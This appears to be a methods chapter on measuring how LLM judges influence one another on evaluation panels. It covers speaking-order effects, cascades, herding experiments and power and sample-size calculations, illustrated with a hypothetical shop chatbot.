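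Human checks of the materials are also useful before the experiment begins. When Zhang and Wu audited theirs, 42 of 48 corrupted rationales were properly corrupted, but only 36 of 50 paraphrases strictly preserved the meaning. If a paraphrase changes a fact, a judge responding to that change would wrongly appear sensitive to wording.

For a criterion such as friendliness, the shop could write two arguments of equal length for the same verdict on each reply, one strong and one weak. Blind raters would confirm which is stronger, and B would see one of the two at random. The pairing matters because it is easier to argue well that a reply is friendly when it is. If the experimenter instead collected A's arguments and compared B's response to the strong and weak ones, the difference could come from the replies rather than the arguments.

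If B's friendliness rating rises by 0.8 after a strong argument and 0.7 after a weak one, B is responding mainly to the presence of an argument. If the weak argument raises the rating by only 0.1, the quality of the reasons accounts for most of the change after the strong one. The raters should see the customer's messages and the returns policy, because otherwise an argument built on an invented fact can look stronger.

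## Speaking order and cascades when judges read one another

In the tests so far, judge B reads a message that judge A has already finished. In a live panel discussion, judge C also reads B's reply to A, and A reads C's reply in the next round. An early verdict can therefore change every later message.

Suppose the panel is discussing the chatbot's reply about the earphones. If judge B spoke first, it would point out that the shop doesn't take back earphones with a broken seal. But judge A speaks first and accepts the reply, and B writes only "I agree." Judge C never learns about the exception, and rearranging the finished messages won't reveal it.

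### A stronger model speaking first or last

Xu and colleagues measured the total effect of speaking order in debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. They tested ten such pairings on about 200 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests covering academic subjects, graduate-level science and algebra. Each debate ran for four rounds, and a majority vote on the last round's answers decided the result.

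| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Group adopted the stronger model's answer in a disagreement | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group's final answer was correct | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Working alone, the stronger models got 62.3% of the questions right and the weaker ones 41.3%. The groups did better than the stronger models alone in either speaking order, though a group had twelve messages to reach an answer and a lone model had one.

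Speaking order changed influence much more than accuracy. About 45% of the questions counted as disagreements, so a 21-point shift in influence amounts to about 9 questions in every 100. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, so on many of those 9 questions, adopting the stronger model's answer probably made no difference or made the result worse.

In a further test, the stronger model spoke last, and a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. When the researchers also made the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model's influence rose by another 3 points, but accuracy fell by 0.9. Maximizing the best judge's influence is therefore a poor goal for a panel.

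The order effect was larger when the models were closer in ability. On average, the stronger model was 21 points more accurate than the weaker one, and the order effect at that gap was also 21 points. On the researchers' fitted line, the effect is about 25 points at a gap of 11 and 17 at a gap of 31. Judges on a panel are often of similar strength, so the 25-point figure may be more relevant to them. However, the stronger model in all ten pairings was either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, so the evidence is less varied than the number of pairings suggests.

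Xu and colleagues call the result a first-speaker bias, but a model that speaks last may also lose because it is outnumbered. It follows two answers from copies of the same model, which will often agree with each other. Putting the stronger model in the middle would help separate these explanations. The three-judge layout described earlier includes that position because it uses all six orders.

Only the first speaker formed its answer without reading anyone else's, which may also matter. The researchers collected isolated answers from every model but didn't put them into the debates. In the ICML 2020 trial, where reviewers had written their own reviews before the discussion, the first speaker had no detectable advantage. An experimenter can test whether this matters by running each speaking order with and without each judge's own isolated verdict in its prompt. If the order effect shrinks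 when judges see their earlier verdicts, collecting those verdicts first is an easy way to protect a panel.

These were question-answering debates, and judging differs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. A model can often show that an algebra answer is right, which may help a late speaker persuade the others, but it can't prove that a reply is friendly. A choice between accepting and rejecting also leaves no third answer for the group to settle on. The study gives good reason to expect speaking order to matter on a panel of judges, but measuring the size of the effect requires an experiment with judges.

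### Why early speakers and late messages can both win

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* seems to contradict this result, because viewpoints that models had written separately had more influence when they appeared later. Compared with the ordinary arrangement, using the answer key to put the correct viewpoints last raised accuracy on logic and geometry questions by 23 points for Qwen2.5 3B and about 4 points for GPT-4o-mini.

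They also gave Qwen2.5 7B three logic questions, each with 40 correct and 40 wrong viewpoints. The model was right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the question, when the correct viewpoints came last, and 0% to 4% of the time when the wrong ones did. Ten or fewer wrong viewpoints placed after the 40 correct ones were enough to reduce accuracy to about half. The effect was very large here, but three questions and one small model are too few to show how large it usually is.

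The two findings are compatible because nobody in the second experiment had read anyone else's message before writing. To see how both can hold, suppose A and B disagree when they judge alone, and C decides between them. Whoever speaks second copies the first speaker half the time. If the two messages still disagree, C follows the one displayed last 60% of the time. The table shows how often A's original verdict wins:

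| | A's message displayed first | A's message displayed last |
|---|---|---|
| A spoke first | 70% | 80% |
| B spoke first | 20% | 30% |

In an ordinary transcript, the first speaker's message also appears first, so the experimenter sees only the 70% and the 30%. The 40-point difference combines a 50-point advantage from speaking first with a 10-point penalty from appearing first. The first speaker therefore usually wins, even though C favors the message that appears last.

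This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies also used different models and questions. Shuffling the display order of messages saved from live discussions would test it by filling in all four cells. The judges should state their verdicts and reasons in full without mentioning one another, because "I agree with A" would look odd if it appeared above A's message.

### Whether an early lead lasts

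An advantage from speaking first may fade as a discussion goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), models played a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated politics. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. Another model scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a political position.

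The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order affected the average scores in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence (p ≤ 0.01 for each). Early in the debates, all three speakers leaned further right if the Republican had opened and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing statements, their scores tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had opened.

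This fading may not carry over to judges. The partisans had assigned views to return to, whereas a judge has no assigned verdict on a chatbot's reply. The request for closing remarks could also have hidden an order effect that was still present one round earlier. In a separate comparison, Bandaru and colleagues found that speakers, especially the Republican, departed further from their earlier positions when asked for closing remarks than when the debate continued for another round.

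In Xu and colleagues' debates, speaking order still had a large effect after four rounds. An experimenter should record every judge's verdict after every round, then compare the speaking orders round by round. This matters most for panels that stop as soon as the judges agree, because they may stop before an early lead fades.

Discussion can also make a model less likely to follow the majority. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisited the experiment in *Herd Behavior*, in which a prompt told a model how many peers had chosen each answer. When the model instead had to infer its peers' opinions from a round-table discussion, it followed them significantly less, and in some setups not at all. The new design both removed the explicit counts and added a live exchange, so it can't show which change mattered. Still, a judge's response to being told that four judges accepted a reply is a poor guide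 to how it will behave in a discussion with them.

### Judges that debate

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied discussions between actual judges. A judge scored two answers, and a critic, whose prompt encouraged it to disagree, responded. The judge then kept or revised its scores, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran each debate twice, changing one feature of the prompt, such as the order of the two answers. They measured consistency as the share of pairs that received the same verdict both times. The table shows consistency when they swapped the order of the answers in 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of answers to open-ended questions.

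| Judge and critic | No debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, with itself as critic | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with itself as critic | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with itself as critic | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B, with Llama 3.3 70B as critic | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 32B, with DeepSeek-V3 as critic | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |

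Consistency also fell after the first round when the researchers lengthened one answer, told the judge that most people favored one of the answers, or asked it to reason through the task first. Consistency didn't recover much in later rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

Noise could explain at least part of the drop. Each debate adds several messages that the models generate partly at random, and a critic that looks for reasons to disagree gives the judge more chances to change its verdict. Two runs of the same debate might therefore produce different verdicts more often than two runs of a judge working alone. Repeating the identical debate would measure this noise so that it could be subtracted, and counting how often the judge chose the same slot in both orders would show whether it favored one slot. Without these checks, the drop is better evidence that debate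 makes verdicts less stable than that it makes judges more biased.

The choice of critic mattered a great deal, as the last two rows show. The researchers also tried a critic modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 79.3% without debate to 83.1% after three rounds. The results of an experiment on a panel therefore apply only to that combination of judges, and replacing one calls for a new test.

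Ma and colleagues also tested a setup without discussion, in which one model read the judges' independent verdicts in shuffled order and either picked the best or wrote its own. Its consistency when the answers were swapped was typically within about 2 points of a single judge's. But on a second set of answer pairs, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 79.3% to 85.4% when it wrote a verdict after reading those of four judges.

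A system in which judges confer can work well. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel built at Amazon in which each judge separately lists the mistakes in a long solution to a problem. Either one model then merges the lists, or the judges debate them. On solutions to competition math problems, a panel of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored up to 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did alone. The panel cost 8% as much as Claude Opus 4.6 when one model merged the lists and 16% when the judges debated them.

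In the debates, a moderator picks the next speaker, giving priority to judges involved in unresolved disagreements. This is a sensible way to run a discussion, but the order then depends on what the judges have already written, so the logs can't be used to measure the effect of speaking order. To measure it, an experimenter could have the moderator list all the judges with unresolved disagreements, then pick one of them at random.

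### How a cascade starts

In a cascade, judges follow earlier verdicts regardless of what their own reading suggests, so later verdicts add no new information. This can happen even if every judge reasons well.

Suppose half of the shop's replies are good, each judge working alone is right 80% of the time, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated. They give verdicts in turn, without reasons, and each judge sees all the earlier verdicts. A and B both accept a reply, but C's own reading favors rejection. Two acceptances are stronger evidence than one rejection, so C should accept. D can work out that C would have accepted either way, so D learns nothing from C's verdict. That puts D in the same position as C, so D should also accept, as should every later judge.

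If A and B disagree, their verdicts cancel out and C judges as if it were first. This assumes that B follows its own reading when it conflicts with A's. Two judges in a row are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so the chain eventually settles on the wrong verdict in 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or 5.9%, of cases. Adding more judges to the chain doesn't lower this rate. By contrast, the majority of nine isolated judges would be wrong 2.0% of the time, and the majority of 99 almost never.

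Judges could break the cascade by giving their reasons. If C wrote that the seal on the earphones was broken, D would have new information that C's verdict alone would not have revealed. The risk of a cascade is greatest when judges see only scores or a running tally.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

A single chain can't show whether its outcome was inevitable or depended on the first few choices. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts solved this problem by offering people the same 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online "worlds." People in one independent world couldn't see what others had downloaded, while people in eight influence worlds saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The sociologists ran the experiment twice, once with the songs arranged at random and once with the most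 popular songs at the top.

Every influence world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences in which songs became hits were due to chance combined with influence. Success was more unequal and less predictable in the influence worlds, especially when popular songs were listed first.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. Each simulated visitor had an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the count that the next visitor saw.

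Each model had 17 worlds:

| Condition | Worlds | Visitors per world | Counts visible | Order of songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | No | Random |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Random |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Most recommended first |

Comparing weak influence with the independent world measures the effect of showing counts. Comparing strong with weak influence measures the additional effect of moving popular songs to the top.

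A song's share is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. The researchers used these shares to define two measures:

divergence of a world = sum over songs of share × ln(share / share in the independent world)

unpredictability = average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, over all songs and all pairs of worlds

For divergence, they added half a recommendation to every song to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose two songs had equal shares in the independent world. If one song had 80% of the recommendations in an influence world, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or 0.19. If the same song had 80% in every influence world, unpredictability would be zero, because influence favored that song each time. If one song had 80% in one world and the other song had 80% in the next, unpredictability between those two worlds would be 0.6, although the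 divergence of each would still be 0.19.

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices in both influence conditions. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, compared with about 0.3 points between random halves of the independent world. The 2.4-point difference is larger than the average share, which is 2.1% with 48 songs. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 in the models without step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the effect of influence.

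On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in the original experiment under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. Reasoning models were less susceptible. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as people did. Models that scored higher on a general intelligence index also tended to diverge less.

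The researchers then checked what best predicted a song's success. The table shows correlations between songs' shares in the influence worlds and either their shares in the independent world or their shares among the first 30 visitors. (The columns for the first 30 visitors use only later visitors to measure success.)

| | Weak influence: independent world | Weak influence: first 30 visitors | Strong influence: independent world | Strong influence: first 30 visitors |
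|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 visitors predicted a song's success better than 1,440 independent visitors did, for all 13 models. In Gemma's worlds, the first 30 almost completely determined the final ranking. Without influence, the larger group should be the better predictor. This comparison is needed because a high correlation with the first 30 visitors is weak evidence of influence by itself, since a good song would do well among both early and late visitors anyway.

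A cascade can also correct itself if later visitors increasingly choose the songs they would have chosen alone. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each influence world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and correlated the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent world. Among people, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence, and it increased in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was near zero.

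A change near zero is less worrying when a model's early recommendations already closely match its independent ranking, because the model has little to correct. Gemma's early recommendations matched poorly, so a change near zero means the mismatch lasted for the whole experiment.

The comparison with people is rough. People listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked, while the models read lyrics and always picked four titles. People also strongly favored songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, whereas most models barely did. So when lists were ordered by popularity, people may have been responding partly to position, which makes the comparison under weak influence more informative.

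Judges on a panel may be less prone to cascades than these simulated visitors. A song that nobody picked from the list could never get a recommendation, so popularity affected which songs the models read as well as how they judged them. When the researchers let each visitor read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. If a panel has to judge every reply, popularity can't affect which replies it reads. But if one model picks the most promising answers for others to judge, showing that model the running scores would be risky because they could affect which answers it picks.

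### One long chain is one observation

Suppose 300 judges vote in turn on one borderline reply, each seeing the running tally, and 270 accept it. If the first two judges had happened to reject the reply, perhaps only 30 would have accepted it. The experimenter has observed a single chain and can infer little from it about how the next one would end. Treating the votes as independent would therefore make the margin of error around the 90% acceptance rate too small. Ten separate chains of 30 judges would use the same number of requests and provide ten observations.

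In the same way, eight influence worlds of 720 visitors each provide eight observations of how a world turns out, not 5,760. Hashemi and colleagues make a similar point about their correlations, which use 384 pairs of shares from 48 songs in eight worlds. The pairs aren't independent because the songs in a world compete for the same recommendations, and they report these correlations without significance tests.

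This problem can be easy to miss when many people or models judge the same few discussions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story, and they were right more often when the correct side spoke first. But there were only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every debate about a given story. The 22-point gap mentioned earlier therefore comes from comparing two stories with two others, and the culprits may have been easier to identify in the first two. Generating debates in both speaking orders for every story would rule out this explanation.

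The three-judge layout avoids the problem if each of the 600 replies has its own discussion in a fresh context, because the discussions then form 600 short chains. If the panel retains earlier replies or keeps a running tally of how often each judge was overruled, all 600 discussions become one long chain. The experimenter would then need to run several separate sessions and randomize the speaking order by session.

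Experimenters can also detect influence by repeating the whole discussion of a borderline reply. Suppose each of three judges, working alone, accepts the reply half the time. Their verdicts would be unanimous 25% of the time, or in about five of 20 panels. If the experimenter runs 20 panels in which the judges read one another and 18 are unanimous, nine for acceptance and nine for rejection, the judges are following one another to a verdict that depends on chance. An experimenter who ran only one panel would probably have seen a 3–0 vote and thought the reply was an easy case.

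Real judges won't accept a reply exactly half the time, so the baseline should come from verdicts they give in isolation. The experimenter can collect 20 such verdicts on the reply from each judge and randomly group them into 20 simulated panels, with one verdict from each judge per panel. If live panels are unanimous much more often than simulated ones, but their verdicts differ from panel to panel at least as much, then conferring makes a panel look more certain without making its verdict more repeatable.

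## How many items, repeats and panels are needed

An experiment should be large enough to detect the smallest influence that would change a decision. Suppose the earphone shop will launch a new chatbot only if judge B accepts at least 80% of its replies, and past versions have usually scored within 5 percentage points of that threshold. If seeing judge A's verdicts shifts B's acceptance rate by 5 points, that could decide whether the shop launches, but a half-point shift rarely would.

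On a leaderboard, the gaps between neighboring systems determine how small an influence matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) lists the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of one MMLU-Pro leaderboard, based on 12,032 questions. The gaps range from 0.08 to 6.61 points, and eight are below 2 points. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so no judge affects these scores. But on a judge-scored leaderboard with similar gaps, an influence that favored one model by 2 points could easily change the ranking.

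It is tempting to aim for the smallest difference imaginable, but halving the difference quadruples the number of items.

### The formula for paired verdicts

Power is the probability that an experiment gives a statistically significant result when the true effect has a stated size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. That requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, of which 1.96 are needed to reach significance and another 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time.

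Suppose B judges each reply twice in fresh contexts, once with A's verdict in the prompt and once without. Only the discordant replies, on which B's two verdicts differ, show which way A's verdict moves B. If d is the discordant share and δ is the difference in acceptance rates, McNemar's test needs about this many replies:

items = 7.85 × d / δ²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.8 (before rounding). If A's verdict raises B's acceptance rate from 25% to 30%, and 15% of replies are discordant, the experimenter needs 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 replies. An experiment with n replies can reliably detect a difference of at least 2.8 × √(d/n). It can also detect smaller effects, but will miss them more often.

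If the shop instead splits its replies into two separate groups, with acceptance rates of 25% and 30%, it needs about 1,250 in each:

items per group = 7.85 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05²

Pairing needs far fewer replies because it removes the effect of some replies being easier to accept than others. If B's two verdicts on a reply were unrelated, 40% of replies would be discordant and pairing would need about 1,260 replies, roughly the size of one of the two separate groups. The number needed falls as the discordant share approaches its minimum of 5%. Across 40 comparisons of real models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one.

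The discordant share, meaning the share of items that are right under one condition and wrong under the other, can matter more than the size of the effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared ways of helping models answer questions about videos. Adding evidence to the prompt changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A 3.0-point gain from this method was therefore stronger evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, which changed more answers both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

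Small experiments can detect only very large effects. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has 45 paired scenarios. It can reliably detect a difference of about 18.5 points if 10 of the pairs are discordant, but the difference must be at least 42.4 points if all 45 are.

An easy mistake with power calculators is to calculate the size of one separate group and multiply it by 1 minus the correlation between the paired results. Kotawala shows that with three common tools this gives about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028. In the free program G*Power, the right option is "Two Dependent Groups (McNemar)", as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

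When a result only just reaches significance, the experiment had about half the items needed for 80% power at that effect size. In Kotawala's example, two small models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions (p = 0.049). If the true gap is 0.46 points, a second test of the same size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

### When pairing isn't possible

Pairing requires that the first reading not affect the second. It fails for a human reviewer who remembers the item, a judge with persistent memory, or a live service that handles each reply only once. It also fails if A's earlier verdicts affect how B judges later replies.

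Whole discussions of the same reply can be paired if each starts in a fresh context. The three-judge layout described earlier didn't do this, since it used only one of six speaking orders for each of its 600 replies. If A accepts half the replies in isolation, B's verdicts on 50 of those replies, where B speaks just after A, would be compared with B's verdicts on another 100, where B speaks first. If B accepts about 68% of these replies, the smallest difference this comparison could reliably detect is about 23 points, before any adjustment for B's isolated verdicts. Running all six orders on every reply would raise the total from 5,400 requests to 14,400. Each of the 300 replies that A accepted in isolation would then provide a pair, and if B's two verdicts differed in 15% of pairs, the smallest detectable difference would fall to about 6 points.

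The relevant items can also be a small fraction of the total. If the question concerns replies that A accepted and B rejected, and these make up 16% of the total, an experimenter needs about 2,900 replies to find 470 of them. An experimenter who randomly assigns the displayed verdict doesn't have to wait for A to disagree.

### What repeated calls are worth

An experimenter short of replies may be tempted to ask B about each one many times. But B's verdicts on the same reply are alike, so a second call adds less information than a new reply would. The formula for effective votes applies here too, with m calls per item and a correlation of r between calls on the same item:

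effective number of calls = total calls / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With five calls on each of 100 replies and a correlation of 0.8 between calls on the same reply, the 500 calls give about as much information as 119 independent ones (500/4.2). More repeats hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 100/0.8, or 125.

A correlation of 0.8 between repeated calls on the same item is realistic. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers matched a reference answer, with ten calls per item. In the subset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten calls gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all their data, treating the ten calls as independent would typically make the standard error 2.7 times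 too small.

The anchoring study by Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid responses, but on only 20 texts. Resampling the texts gave a 0.9-point-wide 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's change in score. Treating its 8,000 calls per prompt as independent would have made the interval only about 0.1 points wide. The calls established very precisely how Claude scored these 20 texts, but generalizing to other texts requires the wider interval. Using 80 texts would roughly halve that interval, even with a quarter as many calls per text.

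Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison, because the difficulty of each reply has already been subtracted out. Suppose that 12 of the 15 points of discordance are re-run noise and the other 3 come from A's verdict affecting some replies more than others. Averaging five calls in each condition divides only the noise by five:

items = 7.85 × (0.12/5 + 0.03) / 0.05²

Using repeats to make 10 requests per reply instead of two reduces the number of replies needed from about 470 to 170, but increases the number of requests from 940 to 1,700. Even with unlimited repeats, the experimenter would need about 90 replies. Repeats are therefore reasonable when replies are scarce or a person has to label each one. Otherwise, the money is better spent on new replies.

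Settling B's verdict on one particular reply is a separate problem that only repeats can solve. Yagubyan found that, on average, a majority vote needed 3 calls to match the majority of 50 calls 90% of the time, and 11 to match it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the questions, it needed 15 calls to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%.

### Items that share a source

Different items may also be related. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdicts, has 250 items on relevance drawn from only 50 topics and 250 on factual accuracy drawn from 125 records. The researchers recomputed their intervals by resampling the topics and records, and none of their conclusions changed. They nearly missed the problem in two of their four tasks, where a script resampled individual items but labeled the result as resampled by source.

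The same formula applies, with m now the number of items per source. If the shop takes five replies from each customer and A's influence has a correlation of 0.1 between replies from the same customer, the shop needs 1.4 times as many replies, or about 660 from 132 customers.

When groups of questions are large, even a tiny correlation within them can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Two neighboring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard differed by 6.61 points, and by the paired formula, 432 questions were enough to detect this difference. But most of the gap came from particular subjects. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups of about 859 questions each, measured a within-group correlation of 0.036, and raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. This correction is appropriate for a claim about subjects in general. If the claim is only about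 these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the differences between them aren't sampling error.

Sometimes all the verdicts in an experiment share one source, such as a single session on one version of a model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for this case. It implies that an experimenter who wants the equivalent of 100 independent verdicts needs 199 if the shared correlation is 0.005. If the correlation is 0.01, no number is enough. The remedy is to run several sessions.

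### Judges, batches and worlds as the sample

One judge is enough for a conclusion about that judge, but for a conclusion about AI judges in general, the sample size is the number of judges. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the change in acceptance rate ranged from −22.3 to +4.2 points across eight judges, with an average of −6.8. Treating the eight as a random sample of judges gives a 95% interval for the average change of about −14 to 0. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because they weren't a random sample and judges with similar training may respond alike. Kohli's nine judges, for example, provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

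When judges work through batches, the number of batches limits precision. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* adds that each batch, or each complete set of balanced batches, needs its own random order. An experimenter who draws one order and reuses it 200 times has randomized only once. Too few batches can also make a sound analysis unreliable. When the researchers tested their Markov model by resampling whole batches, it gave false positives 18% of the time with 30 batches and 6% to 8% with more.

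A discussion that forms one long chain, such as a world in a Music Lab experiment, counts as a single observation. With eight worlds per condition, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.5 times the standard deviation between worlds. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 17 worlds per condition, and detecting half a standard deviation takes 64. Shortening the worlds is a good way to make room for more of them, provided they still last long enough for the influence under study to develop.

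### Comparing one effect with another

Many questions about influence compare two effects. For example, we might ask whether A's name matters more when A gives a reason. We might also ask whether visible verdicts change the gap between two chatbots or raise both scores equally. These are questions about interactions, which take a lot of data to detect.

In a balanced two-by-two experiment with N requests, where individual verdicts have a standard deviation of σ, a main effect compares two halves of the data and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. An interaction compares the difference between two quarters with the difference between the other two, and its standard error is twice as large, 4σ/√N. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many requests as detecting the main effect if the two are the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large.

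*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives this calculation. It also shows that an experiment sized for 80% power on a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. Interactions that do reach significance in such an experiment are, on average, estimated at more than three times their true size.

The sixteenfold rule assumes that the effect is fairly stable across the two groups. If A's name moves B by 40 points when there is a reason and not at all otherwise, the average effect is 20 points and the interaction is 40 points, so both need the same sample size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore recommends deciding in advance whether the second factor should weaken the effect, remove it or reverse it.

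In the earlier factorial example, the average effect of A's name is 15 points, and about 300 requests are enough to detect it. Detecting the 20-point interaction between the name and the reason takes about 670 requests. With the example's 400 requests, power is about 90% for the name but only 58% for the interaction. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, a reporting guideline for medical trials, recommends stating which of these two effects the sample size was meant to detect.

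### Several judges and repeated looks

Testing eight judges separately at the 5% level gives eight chances of a false positive. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by eight, which multiplies the required number of replies by about 1.63, from 470 to 770. Every judge can evaluate the same replies. Correcting for all 40 of Kotawala's comparisons multiplies the uncorrected number by 2.11.

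Comparing every judge with every other requires even more observations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models, or 666 pairs. With 100 paired observations, correcting for multiple comparisons raised the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Restoring the original sensitivity would take almost three times as many observations. Choosing one focal judge and one main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase.

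Testing repeatedly as data come in also raises the false-positive rate. If there is no effect and the experimenter tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, stopping at the first significant result, the false-positive rate is about 14%. An O'Brien–Fleming rule prevents this increase by requiring much stronger evidence to stop early. With five equally spaced looks, it requires a p-value of about 0.000005 at the first and about 0.04 at the last, and the maximum sample is only about 3% larger than with a single look. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) combined a rule of this kind with McNemar's test and a Bonferroni correction, and detected 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 points using 766 to 2,500 pairs per test.

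An anytime-valid test lets the experimenter check the results after every verdict, but it needs more data to reach significance. For the MMLU-Pro comparisons, Kotawala calculated that it would require 2.15 times as many items. One gap of 1.88 points had a p-value of about 0.00006 on an ordinary test but was not significant on the anytime-valid one. Such tests suit a leaderboard that keeps growing better than an experiment with a planned end. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends them to control the chance of any false ranking across all pairs of models.

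Stopping early saves the fewest items when the effect is small. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), close comparisons between models may take almost all the items. An experimenter can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian rule of this kind, which needs items in random order and a model that doesn't change during the test. If the shop judges its refund questions first, for example, the experiment may stop before it reaches any delivery questions.

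### Pilots and simulations

The formula needs a value for the discordant share, which an experimenter rarely knows in advance. With acceptance rates of 25% and 30%, this share could plausibly be from 5% to 40%, which puts the required number between about 160 and 1,260. Re-run noise sets a practical minimum for the share. If identical requests disagree on 12% of replies in both conditions, the discordant share will be at least 12%.

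A pilot with 100 replies narrows the range. If 15 are discordant, the 95% interval for the discordant share is about 9% to 23%, so the main experiment needs between 290 and 730 replies. Planning for the upper end is safer. The pilot's estimate of A's influence is much less useful because its standard error is nearly 4 points, so the main experiment should still be designed to detect the smallest difference that matters.

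The experimenter can also check the discordant share partway through the main experiment and adjust the number of replies. This is safe if the check counts how many verdicts changed without revealing which way they changed. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes this approach for medical tests.

Formulas become unreliable when the experiment has several judges, repeated calls and replies grouped by customer. Simulation handles all of these. Following the procedure in MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, the experimenter:

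1. invents a plausible set of reply difficulties, judge habits, noise and influence, based on the pilot;
2. generates one complete set of verdicts at random;
3. runs the planned analysis and records whether the result is significant;
4. repeats this 1,000 times and counts the significant results.

If 800 of the 1,000 are significant, the power is 80%, give or take 2.5 points. The experimenter should then set the influence to zero and run all 1,000 again. If much more than 5% are still significant, the analysis is wrong, and collecting more data won't fix it.

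### Showing that influence is small

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that A has no influence, since a small experiment would probably miss it. To support the claim of no influence, the experimenter chooses a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and runs an equivalence test. The test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for A's effect lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

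If the true effect is zero, 80% power requires about this many paired replies, where M is the margin:

items = 8.57 × d / M²

With 15% discordance, the test needs about 515 replies for a 5-point margin and about 3,200 for a 2-point margin. Passing it would show only that the net effect is small, since changes in opposite directions cancel. To check for those changes, the experimenter would need a second margin for how much more often B reverses its verdicts after exposure than on an unexposed repeat.

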